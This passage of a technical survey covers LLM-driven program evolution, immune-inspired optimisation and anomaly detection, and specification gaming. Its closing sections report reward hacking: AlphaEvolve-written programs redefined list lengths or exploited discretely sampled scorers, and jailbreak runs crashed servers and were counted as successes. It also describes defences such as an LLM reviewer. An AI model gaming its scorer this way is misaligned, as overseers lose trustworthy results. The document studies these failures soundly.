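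When both methods used the same number of tokens, evolution's best score was at most 5 per cent better than independent sampling's in 12 of the 15 combinations of system and task, and slightly worse in one of those 12. It was 23 to 28 per cent better in the other three, all of which involved the Heilbronn problem of arranging points so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. On this problem, editing a good program kept producing better ones for a long time.

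On average, evolution was 9 per cent better than sampling with equal numbers of candidates and 7 per cent better with equal tokens, so token use explains only a little of the narrow gap. Checking the programs made a much larger difference. On a scheduling task, one evolved program scored five times as high as the best sampled program because it scheduled only 3 of the 300 transactions. With such programs removed, that system's lead on the task fell to 2 per cent.

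The size of the advantage also depends on the model. With Claude Haiku 4.5, evolution again did much better on the Heilbronn problem than on a circle-packing task. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, it was 30 per cent better than sampling on average over three tasks, including one where it had barely beaten sampling with GPT-5 mini. The budgets were fairly small because the comparison had to stop when the independent samples ran out. By then, sampling had almost stopped improving on most of the tasks while evolution was still getting better, so longer runs might favour evolution more.

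## Immune-inspired optimisation and provable closeness to the optimum

For some immune-inspired algorithms, but not for bee-colony algorithms, theorists have proved how close the search gets to the optimum on a standard scheduling problem and the maximum time this takes. The proofs depend on very heavy mutation and on removing candidates that have stopped improving, two features that most genetic algorithms lack.

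### Clonal selection as an algorithm

Burnet proposed clonal selection theory in the 1950s to explain how the body produces antibodies against a particular invader. When a B cell, a type of white blood cell, binds to the invader, it makes many copies of itself. The copies mutate at a high rate, and those that bind better survive to repeat the process.

Corus, Oliveto and Yazdani (2018), in *When Hypermutations and Ageing Enable Artificial Immune Systems to Outperform Evolutionary Algorithms*, analyse Opt-IA, one of the best-known algorithms based on this theory. It gives each candidate an age and repeats four steps:

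1. It copies every candidate a fixed number of times.
2. It mutates each copy heavily. A copy that scores better than its parent gets age zero, and any other copy inherits its parent's age.
3. It adds one to every age and deletes most of the candidates that are over an age limit.
4. It keeps the best of those that remain and fills any empty places with random candidates.

There is no crossover, and a good candidate gets no more copies than a poor one.

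The usual mutation in a genetic algorithm changes about one bit on average. Opt-IA's mutation, called hypermutation, flips bits one after another in random order, never the same bit twice. It evaluates the string after every flip and stops as soon as the string scores better than its parent. In the version that Corus and colleagues study most closely, it flips every bit if it finds no improvement. One hypermutation can therefore test one string at each distance from the parent, from one changed bit to all of them.

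The stopping rule is essential. Without it, hypermutation always flips a fixed share of the bits and evaluates only the result. If it flips 50 bits out of 100, there are about 10^29 equally likely results. Corus and colleagues prove that a single-candidate search of this kind needs exponential time on any function whose number of optima is at most polynomial in n.

On the trap function described earlier, the scores lead the search to the string that differs from the optimum in every bit. From there, hypermutation with the stopping rule finds no improvement until it has flipped every bit, which produces the optimum. The expected time is of order n^2 log n, compared with n^n for the (1+1) EA. But this works only because the local optimum and the global optimum differ in every bit. Corus and colleagues also construct functions on which Opt-IA almost certainly fails while standard evolutionary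 algorithms are efficient.

In *Theoretical Foundations of Immune-Inspired Randomized Search Heuristics for Optimization*, Zarges (2019) describes other forms of heavy mutation. The CLONALG algorithm mutates poor candidates more than good ones. With one common setting for 100-bit candidates, each bit flips with probability 10 per cent if the candidate has half the best score, and 1 per cent if it has the best score. The B-cell algorithm picks a block of neighbouring bits and changes only those.

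Unlike elitism, ageing can delete even the best candidate if it goes too long without improving, much as a bee colony abandons a food source. Zarges reports that the age limit can be hard to set, and that on some functions only a very narrow range works. If the limit is too low, the algorithm deletes candidates before it has had time to improve them, and the search resembles random guessing. If it is too high, ageing has little effect.

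Because ageing can delete an optimum, proofs of eventual convergence for immune algorithms generally assume some form of elitism, as Rudolph's proof did for genetic algorithms. Zarges cites one proof that requires a permanent memory of the best solutions and another that covers only elitist algorithms. Mutation must also be able to reach the optimum, but it may not be if the B-cell algorithm flips every bit in its chosen block. Turning 0000 into 1010 then takes two mutations, and if the first lowers the score, a search that rejects lower scores may never get to the second.

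### Two large jobs and many tiny ones

The number partitioning problem is to divide jobs between two identical machines so that both finish as early as possible. A candidate solution is a string with one bit per job, indicating which machine will do it. The problem is NP-hard, so nobody expects to find an algorithm that solves every case exactly in polynomial time. A natural goal is therefore a schedule that is close to the best.

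The approximation ratio here is a schedule's finishing time divided by the shortest possible finishing time. If two machines share jobs that take 100 hours in total, no schedule can finish in under 50 hours, so one that finishes in 51 has a ratio of at most 1.02.

Carsten Witt constructed a case in which ordinary mutation can get stuck on a schedule almost 4/3 as long as the best one. For example, two machines might have to share two large jobs of 33 hours each and 340 tiny jobs of six minutes each, which add up to 34 hours. The best schedule puts one large job and 170 tiny ones on each machine and finishes after 50 hours. If both large jobs are on one machine and all the tiny ones are on the other, the schedule takes 66 hours, which is 1.32 times as long.

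Moving one large job makes this schedule worse, because the other machine then has 67 hours of work. Moving a tiny job to the machine with the large ones also makes it worse. To avoid making it worse, the search must move one large job and at least ten tiny jobs in the opposite direction in a single step. With the (1+1) EA's mutation rate of 1/n, the probability of such a step is about one in 1.8 billion. If the 34 hours consist of 3,400 jobs instead of 340, at least 100 of them must move at once, and the average wait rises to around 10^162 evaluations.

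Most runs never get into this position. A random start puts about half the tiny jobs on each machine. If the two large jobs start on the same machine, that machine has about 83 hours of work and the other has 17, so moving a large job is a great improvement. The search gets stuck only if it first moves nearly all the tiny jobs off that machine, which should happen in fewer than one run in a thousand in this example. But Corus, Oliveto and Yazdani (2018), in *Artificial Immune Systems Can Find Arbitrarily Good Approximations*, show that the probability of getting stuck does not tend to zero as the number of jobs grows. Since the wait after getting stuck grows exponentially, so does the average wait over all runs.

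From the stuck schedule, over 99 per cent of hypermutations find an improvement. A hypermutation moves jobs to the opposite machine one at a time in random order, and the first large job comes up after 114 moves on average. Before then, it has usually moved more than ten tiny jobs, which brings the finishing time below 66 hours and ends the hypermutation. Moving tiny jobs one by one then leads to the optimum. Corus and colleagues prove that the whole search takes order n^2 evaluations on average.

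When a schedule is stuck, ageing removes it at the age limit and restarts the search from a random schedule. Half of all random schedules put the large jobs on different machines, and from most of these the search soon reaches the optimum. The expected total time is of order n^2 plus the age limit.

### Reaching any fixed ratio

These results concern one family of cases, but Corus and colleagues also prove a guarantee for every set of jobs. For any fixed ε above zero, a single-candidate search with hypermutation finds a schedule with a ratio of at most 1 + ε in expected polynomial time. The average number of evaluations is at most

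n × e^3 × 2^(2/ε) ÷ (ε^(2/ε + 1) × (1 − ε)^2) + 2n^3 × (2^(2/ε) + 1).

If ε stays the same, this grows as n^3. But it grows extremely fast as the ratio approaches 1, as these values for 1,000 jobs show:

| Ratio | Upper bound on average evaluations |
|---|---|
| 3/2 | 3.4 × 10^10 |
| 4/3 | 1.4 × 10^11 |
| 7/6 | 1.5 × 10^18 |
| 1.1 | 2.6 × 10^31 |

The proof treats roughly the 2/ε longest jobs as large, so each of the others takes at most a fraction ε/2 of the total work. Suppose a schedule can't be improved by moving a single job. If the busier machine has one of the smaller jobs, the two machines' loads differ by at most that job's length, since otherwise moving it would help. The schedule's finishing time is then at most 1 + ε/2 times the optimum, which is good enough.

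A schedule that is stuck at a worse ratio must therefore have only large jobs on its busier machine. Such schedules have at most 2^(2/ε) different finishing times, and because the search never accepts a worse schedule, it has to escape from schedules with each finishing time at most once. A hypermutation has some minimum probability of arranging the large jobs well while moving few of the small ones. This minimum depends on ε but not on the number of jobs, n, so the time is polynomial in n. It is tiny when ε is small, which is why the bound grows so fast as ε shrinks.

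The true running times may be far below these bounds, but specialised methods have much better guarantees. In 1969 Ronald Graham analysed a rule that takes the jobs from longest to shortest and gives each to the machine with less work so far. It guarantees a ratio of 7/6 to the optimum, and for 1,000 jobs it needs only around 10,000 steps. Ibarra and Kim later found a method whose running time grows as n/ε^2. Ignoring constants, it would take about ten million steps to get within 1 per cent of the optimum for 1,000 jobs.

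A user who knows the problem is number partitioning should choose one of these methods. The case for the immune algorithm is that it reaches such ratios without being designed for this problem.

Evolutionary algorithms with ordinary mutation can also reach any fixed ratio if they restart often enough. In Witt's analysis, each run lasts only about n × ln(1/ε) evaluations, so the user must choose the ratio in advance. Corus and colleagues point out that a search restarted on this schedule would fail even on an easy problem such as OneMax, which needs on the order of n log n evaluations. With hypermutation, the user does not have to choose a ratio or a restart schedule.

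Ageing restarts the search without needing a target ratio, but the user still has to choose the age limit. Corus and colleagues argue that this choice depends mostly on the mutation operator. Ordinary mutation takes about e·n evaluations to make one particular single-bit change, so an age limit that grows somewhat faster than n gives the search time to find any such improvement. Their bound for ageing grows only as n^2 if the age limit grows no faster than n^2, but its constant is more than 10^27 for a ratio of 4/3.

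### Slower on easy functions, and a partial remedy

Hypermutation wastes many evaluations when a single flip would be enough. Suppose a search on OneMax has 99 of 100 bits right. Hypermutation succeeds only if it flips the one incorrect bit first, which has probability 1/100. Otherwise it makes 100 evaluations without finding an improvement. The last step therefore takes 9,901 evaluations on average, compared with about 270 for the (1+1) EA. Over the whole run, hypermutation needs order n^2 log n evaluations on OneMax and order n^3 on LeadingOnes, compared with n log n and n^2 for the (1+1) EA.

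Corus, Oliveto and Yazdani (2018), in *Fast Artificial Immune Systems*, reduce this waste by evaluating only some of the strings. Their operator still flips the bits one by one, but evaluates the first and last strings with probability 1/e each. For the other strings in the first half of the sequence, the probability of evaluation after the i-th flip is γ/i, where γ is a small constant or shrinks slowly with n. The probabilities rise symmetrically in the second half.

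This pattern occurs because vastly more strings lie at middle distances from the parent than very close to it or very far from it. A test at either extreme therefore has a better chance of hitting a particular target.

On 100 bits with γ = 1/log₂ n, an unsuccessful hypermutation now takes about two evaluations instead of 100. Correcting the last bit on OneMax takes about 530 evaluations, which is still twice as many as the (1+1) EA takes, but the running times on OneMax and LeadingOnes now grow at the same rates as for the (1+1) EA.

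Corus, Oliveto and Yazdani (2020), in *Fast Immune System Inspired Hypermutation Operators for Combinatorial Optimisation*, prove that the new operator lowers the bound for number partitioning from order n^3 to n^2 for any fixed ratio. This improvement was not obvious in advance, because the proof of the ratio relies on moving about half the jobs, and the new operator seldom evaluates such schedules. It takes somewhat longer to escape from a stuck schedule, but it saves more time on the single-job improvements between escapes. On Witt's example, the bound falls from order n^2 to n log n.

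The new operator does not combine well with ageing on every problem. On the function Cliff, the score rises with the number of ones, drops sharply at one point, then rises again to the optimum. Ageing can get a search past the drop if the old candidates die just after one of them produces a worse candidate on the far side. The new candidate must then survive and improve in small steps.

When γ is around 1/log n, hypermutation is likely to interrupt this climb by finding a better-scoring string back on the near side of the drop. Corus and colleagues prove that the search then needs exponential time if the drop is wide. When γ is 1/(n log^2 n), the full algorithm takes order n log n evaluations with suitable settings. But on 100 bits, only about one hypermutation in 550 evaluates any string between its first flip and its last, and Corus and colleagues acknowledge that this setting effectively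 switches hypermutation off.

Heavy mutation is also no longer unique to immune algorithms. Some recent evolutionary algorithms draw a new mutation rate at each step from a distribution that occasionally gives very high values. Corus and colleagues show that one of these also finds schedules within any fixed ratio above 1 of the optimum, using on the order of n^2 evaluations.

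## Immune-inspired anomaly detection and the anomalies it cannot detect

Clonal selection improves a solution step by step, while negative selection, another idea from immunology, produces a classifier that labels new data as normal or anomalous. The classifier learns only from normal samples, which suits computer security, where records of ordinary activity are plentiful but the next attack may not resemble any earlier one.

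The method guarantees no alarms on the samples it learned from, but it can raise false alarms on new normal data and miss anomalies. With most kinds of detector, there are some anomalies it can never detect.

### Discarding the detectors that match normal data

The body makes T cells, another type of white blood cell, with more or less random receptors. In the thymus, it destroys the T cells that bind to its own proteins. Negative selection copies this process:

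1. Generate a random detector, which is a pattern that matches some of the possible data.
2. Discard the detector if it matches any normal sample.
3. Repeat until there are enough detectors.
4. Compare new data with the detectors, and raise an alarm if any of them matches.

Suppose the normal samples are the strings 0011 and 1010, and each detector tests two adjacent positions. There are 12 possible detectors, because each of the three adjacent pairs of positions can hold four bit patterns. Five of them match a normal string and are discarded. The other seven are kept, where x marks a position the detector does not test: 01xx, 11xx, x00x, x10x, x11x, xx00 and xx01. The string 0100 matches three of these, so it raises an alarm.

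The algorithm cannot raise an alarm on 0011 or 1010, because it has discarded every detector that matches them. But if 0111 is also normal and is missing from the samples, the detector 01xx will raise a false alarm on it.

Normal behaviour can also change after training, for example when a company installs new software. Greensmith, Whitbrook and Aickelin (2010), in *Artificial Immune Systems*, warn that the resulting false alarms can cripple a security system. They consider negative selection suitable only for small problems where the set of normal data is small and unlikely to change.

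### Two strings that no detector can catch

The string 0010 is not in the normal samples, yet no valid detector matches it. It begins with 00 like 0011, has 01 in the middle like both samples, and ends with 10 like 1010. Any detector that matched 0010 would therefore also match a normal sample, and the algorithm would discard it. The same is true of 1011. The seven detectors catch the other 12 abnormal strings, but generating more detectors would not catch these two.

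D'haeseleer, Forrest and Helman (1996), in *An Immunological Approach to Change Detection*, call such strings holes. They arise when two normal strings share a stretch of bits, because an abnormal string can then begin like one and end like the other. Crossing 0011 and 1010 at their midpoints would produce both holes here.

Longer detectors can still leave holes: those that test three adjacent positions miss 0010 and 1011. Detectors that test all four positions leave no holes, but each catches only one string, so covering every abnormal string takes 14 detectors. The classifier would then raise an alarm at any string absent from its training data.

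Holes can be useful because, as D'haeseleer and colleagues point out, they lie close to normal strings and make the method tolerant of noise. The classifier is right to ignore 0010 if it is a harmless variation on normal activity, but if it is an attack assembled from pieces of normal activity, the classifier misses it. Nothing in the normal samples distinguishes the two cases.

One remedy for holes is to use different matching rules on different computers. The detector 0xx0, which tests only the first and last positions, catches 0010 without matching either sample, and 1xx1 catches 1011. D'haeseleer and colleagues also note that detectors of varying precision can eliminate holes, because very specific ones can fill the gaps. The classifier then flags new normal strings as anomalies too.

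### How many detectors it takes

D'haeseleer and colleagues give formulas for the number of detectors needed. Let p be the probability that a random detector matches a random string. If matches are independent, N detectors all miss an abnormal string with probability of about (1 − p)^N. To keep this miss rate down to f, the number of detectors must be about

−ln(f) ÷ p.

With p at 0.05 and a miss rate of 10 per cent, about 46 detectors are enough.

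Most random candidates do not survive, however. With s normal samples, a candidate matches none of them with probability (1 − p)^s, so the algorithm has to generate about

−ln(f) ÷ (p × (1 − p)^s)

candidates. That is about 600 for 50 normal samples, 7,800 for 100 and 1.3 million for 200. More specific detectors reduce this cost. If p is 0.005, the algorithm needs about 460 detectors, but for 200 samples it has to generate only about 1,250 candidates to get them.

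The formulas overestimate coverage when few candidates survive. The survivors then tend to resemble one another and match many of the same strings, so they cover less than independent detectors would. The formulas also do not account for holes.

D'haeseleer and colleagues measured the effect on 250 random normal strings of 32 bits. Each detector was also a 32-bit string, and it matched another string if the two agreed on at least r adjacent bits. They aimed to miss at most 10 per cent of abnormal strings.

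| Adjacent bits that must agree (r) | Matching probability (p) | Detectors needed, by formula | Detectors needed, by greedy placement | Undetectable strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.051 | 45 | target out of reach | 518 million |
| 9 | 0.024 | 94 | 76 | 2.2 million |
| 10 | 0.012 | 196 | 153 | 24,911 |
| 11 | 0.0056 | 410 | 313 | 2,649 |

When r is 8, no set of detectors can bring the miss rate down to 10 per cent, because about 12 per cent of the 4.3 billion possible strings are holes. The formula nevertheless gives 45 detectors as enough.

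Greedy placement chooses each new detector to match as many as possible of the abnormal strings that existing detectors miss. It also keeps an exact count of the strings still unmatched, so it can stop once the miss rate is low enough. The guaranteed detection rate is a share of all possible abnormal strings, each counted equally, but real attacks are not drawn evenly from those strings. If they tend to resemble normal activity, many of them may fall into the holes, and the true miss rate could be far above 10 per cent.

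Several computers can share the work of detection. For a program file of 3.2 megabytes, D'haeseleer and colleagues found that between 30,000 and 120,000 detectors, depending on r, were enough to catch about half of the abnormal strings. If ten computers each had an independent set of detectors this good, all ten would miss a given abnormal string about once in 1,000 times. Adding computers does not help with holes, which every computer using the same matching rule would miss.

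### Training without generating detectors

D'haeseleer and colleagues also avoided generating and discarding so many candidates. Their method builds a table of the patterns that normal strings rule out, then constructs valid detectors directly from it. The running time grows in proportion to the number of samples and detectors, but the table has on the order of 2^r entries for each position, which is 256 when r is 8 and about a billion when r is 30.

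Elberfeld and Textor (2011), in *Negative selection algorithms on strings with efficient training and linear-time classification*, removed this exponential cost by not generating detectors at all. From the normal samples, they build an automaton, a simple machine that reads a string one symbol at a time and gives the same answer as the complete set of valid detectors would. Building it takes time of order

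number of samples × string length × r × number of symbols in the alphabet.

For 200 samples of 32 bits and r = 8, this takes about 100,000 steps, ignoring constants. Classifying a new string then takes time proportional to its length.

With detectors like those in the four-bit example, a string escapes the complete set of detectors exactly when each of its adjacent pairs occurs at the same position in some normal sample. A program can check this from a list of normal pairs without storing any detectors. This shortcut makes training faster, but it gives the same answers as the complete set and so leaves the same holes.

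In *Negative Selection Algorithms*, Textor describes a version that counts how many valid detectors match a string and uses the total as an anomaly score. In the four-bit example, 0100 scores 3 and 0110 scores 2. Users can reduce false alarms by raising the score needed for an alarm, but they will miss more anomalies. Training samples and holes always score 0, so no threshold can separate them.

### Spheres in 41 dimensions

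When the data are lists of numbers rather than strings, detectors are usually spheres. The V-Detector algorithm picks a random point and grows a sphere around it until it reaches the nearest normal sample. The algorithm stops adding spheres when enough random test points in a row fall inside existing ones.

*A Comparative Study of Real-Valued Negative Selection to Statistical Anomaly Detection Techniques* (Stibor, Timmis and Eckert, 2005) tested this on KDD Cup 1999, a collection of network connections each described by 41 numbers. V-Detector detected between 0.65 and 2.66 per cent of attacks, depending on its settings. A one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary that encloses most of the normal samples, detected about 99.8 per cent. A Parzen window, which estimates how densely normal samples lie around each point, detected 99.93 per cent.

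V-Detector stopped after generating an average of only about 1.4 spheres. In *On the Use of Hyperspheres in Artificial Immune Systems*, the same researchers attribute this to inaccurate coverage estimates and the geometry of high-dimensional space. A sphere of radius 3 in 41 dimensions has a volume of about 5 × 10^10, while the cube that holds the data has a volume of 1. They argue that the spheres still leave a large part of the cube uncovered, because much of its volume lies in distant corners.

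Another possible explanation is that the attacks escaped because they lay in the small part of the cube that V-Detector had not covered, close to normal traffic. By a rough calculation, two random points in this cube are about 2.6 apart on average, so a sphere of radius 3 around one random point contains about 95 per cent of the others. V-Detector's estimate that it had covered nearly all of the cube may therefore have been correct. Covering most of the possible data is a poor goal if real anomalies occupy only a tiny part of it.

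The comparison is less informative about false alarms. V-Detector and the Parzen window raised none, but Stibor and colleagues tested each method on the normal samples it had learned from. They later acknowledged that this explains V-Detector's zero rate and that researchers should avoid such tests. A program that memorised the samples and flagged everything else would have scored almost perfectly but been useless on new traffic.

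Almost 99 per cent of the attacks in the dataset were also of one kind, denial-of-service attacks, which try to overload a computer or network, so a method could score well by recognising only these. The dataset contains duplicate records too, which *BARS* (2026) says a later version removed. These flaws make the other methods' scores less impressive, but they don't excuse V-Detector, which missed nearly all the attacks.

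In *Is Negative Selection Appropriate for Anomaly Detection?*, Stibor, Mohr and colleagues (2005) raise a more fundamental objection. They found that negative selection needed examples of anomalies as well as normal data to classify numerical data accurately, while the one-class support vector machine needed only normal data. If so, negative selection loses its main attraction, which is that it can be trained on normal data alone.

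Textor (2012), in *A comparative study of negative selection based anomaly detection in sequence data*, tested the efficient string-based algorithms on 14 real-world datasets. Negative selection performed slightly better on average than every rival he tried, including methods based on automata and on the frequencies of short substrings. This does not contradict the results for spheres, which came from different data and detectors. Textor had helped to develop the algorithms he tested, and a slight lead on average does not make them the best choice for any particular dataset, but the result is good evidence against dismissing negative selection altogether.

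### Looking for signs of damage

The dendritic cell algorithm takes a different approach to false alarms, based on the danger theory that Polly Matzinger proposed in 1994. According to this theory, the immune system responds to signs of damage rather than to everything foreign, which would explain why it tolerates harmless gut bacteria.

In the algorithm, artificial cells collect items such as running programs, along with signals that suggest safety or danger. After a while, each cell uses its signals to classify its situation as normal or dangerous. The algorithm flags programs that repeatedly appear in dangerous situations as suspicious. An unfamiliar program therefore need not cause an alarm if nothing else is wrong.

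The designer must choose which measurements count as signs of danger, as *Nature-Inspired Intelligent Computing* explains. A bad choice can make the algorithm miss an attack or flag a harmless program that is running during one. Greensmith and colleagues report low false-alarm rates in numerous applications, but Greensmith and Aickelin developed the algorithm. Unlike negative selection, the algorithm does not guarantee that a given set of normal samples will trigger no alarms.

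### Recent evaluations

New versions of negative selection continue to appear, but tests of them are often narrow. *An evaluation of an artificial immune system based approach to anomaly detection* (Widuliński and Wawryn, 2026) adds a second kind of detector to a system that looks for changes in program code, and reports an average improvement of 8.1 per cent in detection accuracy.

In *Quantum Genetic Optimization for Negative Selection Algorithms in Anomaly Detection*, Gamberi and Bianchini (2026) used a simulated quantum computer to evolve detectors for suspicious financial transactions. They tested the method on one dataset and compared it only with a classical version of the same algorithm. The quantum version caught more anomalies but raised more false alarms. Gamberi and Bianchini claim better accuracy in their abstract, although the classical version was more accurate in the first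 test.

As published, their quantum algorithm also omits the step that gives negative selection its guarantee, which is discarding every detector that matches normal data. It can therefore raise alarms on the normal samples. It scores detectors by the share of known anomalies they match, so it also needs labelled anomalies for training. *Earth Surface Immune System for Rapid Monitoring of Unknown Anomalies* (2026) uses the term "negative selection" even more loosely, for matching text prompts to image patches.

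*Negative Selection Algorithm for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (November 2024) makes a broader comparison and reports mixed results on 17 unlabeled datasets that contain both normal and anomalous records. Negative selection guarantees that detectors match none of the records they were trained on, so detectors trained on all the records cannot match the anomalies among them. The algorithm therefore generates 100 random points near each record and counts how many the detectors match. If they match many of these points, the record is probably an anomaly.

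Against 11 other methods, this algorithm ranked first on average for accuracy and for the share of anomalies caught. It ranked sixth for precision, the share of alarms that were correct, and between fifth and eighth on three measures that balance missed anomalies against false alarms. The experiments tried 36 combinations of settings on each dataset. If the reported scores come from the best combination, a user without labelled anomalies should expect lower scores, because they would not know which settings to choose.

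The same problem affects other intrusion detectors. *Where the Numbers Come From* (2026), an audit of published evaluations, found that the released code for a system called MAGIC sets its alarm threshold using the labelled attacks in the test data. A security team installing such a system would have to set the threshold before knowing which connections were attacks.

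## High scores without the intended behaviour

The usual argument for a better search method is that it finds candidates with higher scores, and that candidates with higher scores make better products. Results about running times and approximation ratios support the first claim on the problems they cover, but they do not test the second, because in a theorem the score is the goal by definition. In engineering, the score is a formula someone wrote to stand for the goal, and it can reward things nobody wanted.

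A flaw in a fitness function may not show until the search is powerful. Suppose a designer tries the function on a few hundred ordinary candidates and finds that better designs score higher. This test gives no information about unusual candidates, and a powerful search selects the highest-scoring candidates, whatever the reason for their scores. If some useless candidates score higher than every good one, a search that stops at a good design is more useful than one that reaches the optimum.

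### Falling towers and empty lists

In specification gaming, a candidate gets a high score in a way the designer did not intend, although the scorer follows the designer's rule exactly. A candidate can also exploit a flaw in the scorer or simulator and get a wrong score. In overfitting, the score correctly measures how the candidate did on the tests, but the candidate relies on peculiarities of those tests and does worse under other conditions. Some cases fit more than one description. The distinction still helps in choosing a remedy, which is a new rule for specification gaming, debugging for a flaw, and different tests for overfitting.

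Lehman, Clune and colleagues, in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, published 32 accounts from researchers whose evolutionary experiments had surprised them. Four of these accounts cover all three failures:

| Goal | What the score measured | What evolved | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual creatures that move across the ground | Average speed over ten simulated seconds | Tall, rigid bodies that fell over | Specification gaming |
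| A repaired sorting program | Whether the output was in order | A program that always returned an empty list | Specification gaming |
| Brakes that stop a landing aircraft smoothly | Simulated stress on the aircraft, cable and pilot | Braking so violent that the simulator recorded no force | Flaw in the simulator |
| Networks that learn which objects are food | Success at eating food and avoiding poison | Networks that alternated between eating and not eating | Overfitting |

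In 1994, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures for speed, hoping they would develop limbs or move like snakes. Some instead grew tall and fell over. When a rigid tower topples without slipping, its midpoint moves sideways by about half its height, so a 20-metre tower covers about 10 metres. Over ten seconds, that matches a steady walk at one metre per second, and a taller tower averages a higher speed. Some of the creatures also somersaulted to get further. Sims had to give each creature time to collapse before he started measuring its speed.

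The sorting program came from GenProg, which repairs faulty programs by genetic programming and scores each version by the number of tests it passes. The program returned an empty list, which passed because it contained no numbers in the wrong order. The program would have failed a test that compared the numbers in its output with those in the input.

The aircraft brake controllers that Robert Feldt evolved in 1997 exploited the way computers store numbers. A number too large for the space available can roll over to zero, as a car's odometer does. The controllers applied so much force that the simulator sometimes recorded none, which gave them a perfect score for gentleness. Feldt became suspicious because he had expected the problem to be hard, yet nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once.

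In the food experiment, the researchers changed which objects were poisonous in every generation, so that each network would have to learn during its lifetime which ones to avoid. But they always alternated food and poison. The networks that evolved had almost no connections and ignored most of what they sensed. They did the opposite of whatever had last earned a reward. The researchers solved the problem by randomising the order, so that this rule would be right only about half the time.

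Rewriting a score can create a new loophole. Peter Krcah wanted creatures that jumped, and first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some evolved into tall towers that stood still. He then measured how far the block that had started lowest rose from the ground, so a motionless tower would score nothing. Some of the new creatures scored almost ten times as high as before, which looked like a great improvement until Krcah watched them move. They were long poles with a heavy head, and they toppled head first so that the foot swung up into the air.

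A strange result can still be correct. Babak Hodjat's team evolved a set of rules for choosing which of several signals to pass on, and the winning solution seemed to have too few rules to work. They expected to find a scoring mistake, but when they tested every possible input, the solution was right each time. It relied on the order in which the software applied the rules. Most problems have too many possible inputs to test them all.

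### How common these failures are

The accounts show that experienced researchers can write reasonable-looking scores and still get useless results, but they do not show how often this happens. Lehman and colleagues asked for stories on the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and chose what they call the "greatest hits". Nobody counted the experiments that went as planned, so the 90 submissions could have come from 1,000 experiments, a surprise rate of 9 per cent, or from 100,000, a rate of 0.09 per cent. Some of the accounts also describe results that were better than expected.

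Published papers probably understate the problem. Lehman and colleagues point out that researchers usually fix the fault, rerun the experiment and report only the version that worked. They conclude that surprises are common. Their collection makes this plausible, especially since so many contributors recognised the same kinds of failure, but it cannot show how often surprises occur. They suggest a survey of researchers, which would still depend on what people remember and choose to report.

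### Loopholes when a language model writes the candidates

More recent evidence comes from AlphaEvolve, in which a language model rewrites the candidate programs. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* follows 11 mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve for three months and created more than 2,300 experiments. The paper describes reward hacking, or getting a high score without making progress on the real task, as a frequent failure.

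One mathematician reported that a program had defined its own type of list and redefined its length. AlphaEvolve cannot alter the scorer, but a scorer that checks the length of such a list relies on code that the candidate supplied. If the score were the number of points in a construction, the list could return a length of one thousand while holding only ten points. Random changes to a program would be very unlikely to produce this trick, whereas a language model has been trained on a lot of code that defines new types.

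The system includes a critique step before a run begins, in which a language model is prompted with loopholes that the AlphaEvolve team has already met and checks the user's set-up for them. Users can also try the scorer in a short local test. The critique step was good at finding common loopholes, but others often emerged during the search. One user said that when an experiment seemed to be doing well, it was often cheating.

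The critique step looks for known patterns and runs before the search has written any candidates. The mathematicians therefore started with short runs, looked at the results, changed the score and started again, and only later ran experiments for several days. They usually judged progress from pictures and the mathematical objects, because the programs could be more than a thousand lines long.

The study draws on interviews, messages and usage records, and gives no rate for complaints about loopholes. Its researchers work at Google DeepMind, which built AlphaEvolve, so their praise for the critique step warrants some caution. The same connection makes their admission that loopholes remained common more convincing.

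Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report a similar problem in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They used AlphaEvolve to improve the instructions for a program that writes jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a language model's safeguards. In early runs, some jailbreaks were so long that they crashed the servers, and the scorer counted the missing response as a success. Kramár and colleagues changed the scorer to count it as a failure, which reduced the problem, but such surprises were common enough that they recommend several rounds of small trial runs.

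### Stricter scorers

Georgiev and colleagues report that in the large-scale mathematical runs, AlphaEvolve sometimes exploited scorers that checked a condition only at separate points when it was meant to hold for the whole function. For example, a problem might require a function to be positive everywhere between 0 and 1, while the scorer tests it only at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The function cos(20πx) equals 1 at all 11 of those points but falls to −1 halfway between them. Testing 1,001 evenly spaced points would catch this function but not cos(2000πx).

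A limit on the slope can close this loophole. Suppose the slope is never steeper than M and the test points are a distance d apart. Every point is then within d/2 of a test point, so the function cannot fall by more than Md/2 between the two. If its value is at least Md/2 at every test point, it cannot be negative anywhere. For cos(20πx), M is about 63 and d is 0.1, so the values at the test points would have to be at least 3.1, but they are only 1.

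Someone still has to prove the limit on the slope, and the stricter check guarantees only that the function is not negative. It would not reveal that the mathematician had left out another condition. Georgiev and colleagues also found that AlphaEvolve's search sometimes moved towards trivial solutions, which can satisfy every stated condition and still be of no interest.

Strict scoring can also slow a search. One mathematician in the AlphaEvolve study wanted to cut every edge of a shape with as few hyperplanes (the higher-dimensional equivalent of planes) as possible. A score that counted only complete solutions didn't show whether the search was getting closer. Partial credit would help, but the mathematician warned that a construction that cuts 99 per cent of the edges can be very different from one that cuts them all. A member of the AlphaEvolve team suggested giving partial credit with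 a large penalty for each missed edge.

Georgiev and colleagues made a similar choice when they looked for cylinders that all touch one another. They scored the distances between cylinders, which gave better results than they would have expected from counting how many touched. Partial credit lets the search improve gradually, but it also gives high scores to near misses. A designer can reduce this risk by using one score to guide the search and a separate, strict test to decide whether to accept the result. That test must still be correct. Some AlphaEvolve users took a similar approach by asking for the best score among candidates with no violations.

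### Removing suspected cheats

A single candidate that exploits the scorer can derail an evolutionary run. Its inflated score makes it a likely parent, its offspring inherit the exploit, and the search may abandon legitimate candidates with lower scores. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) describes a system, Vesper, that tries to prevent this. After the scorer has run, a second language-model agent reads the candidate's code and judges whether it solves the problem or exploits the scorer. Vesper excludes suspected exploits from becoming parents.

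This review, unlike AlphaEvolve's critique step, examines the programs the search has produced, so it could catch a trick nobody had foreseen. But the reviewer would have to be very reliable. Suppose one candidate in 100 is a cheat and the reviewer misses one cheat in 20. A run of 2,000 candidates would contain about 20 cheats, and the chance that at least one gets through is 64 per cent. Selection would then favour that candidate because of its high score. A reviewer can also reject a valid but odd solution, as Hodjat's team might have done if they had trusted their first impression.

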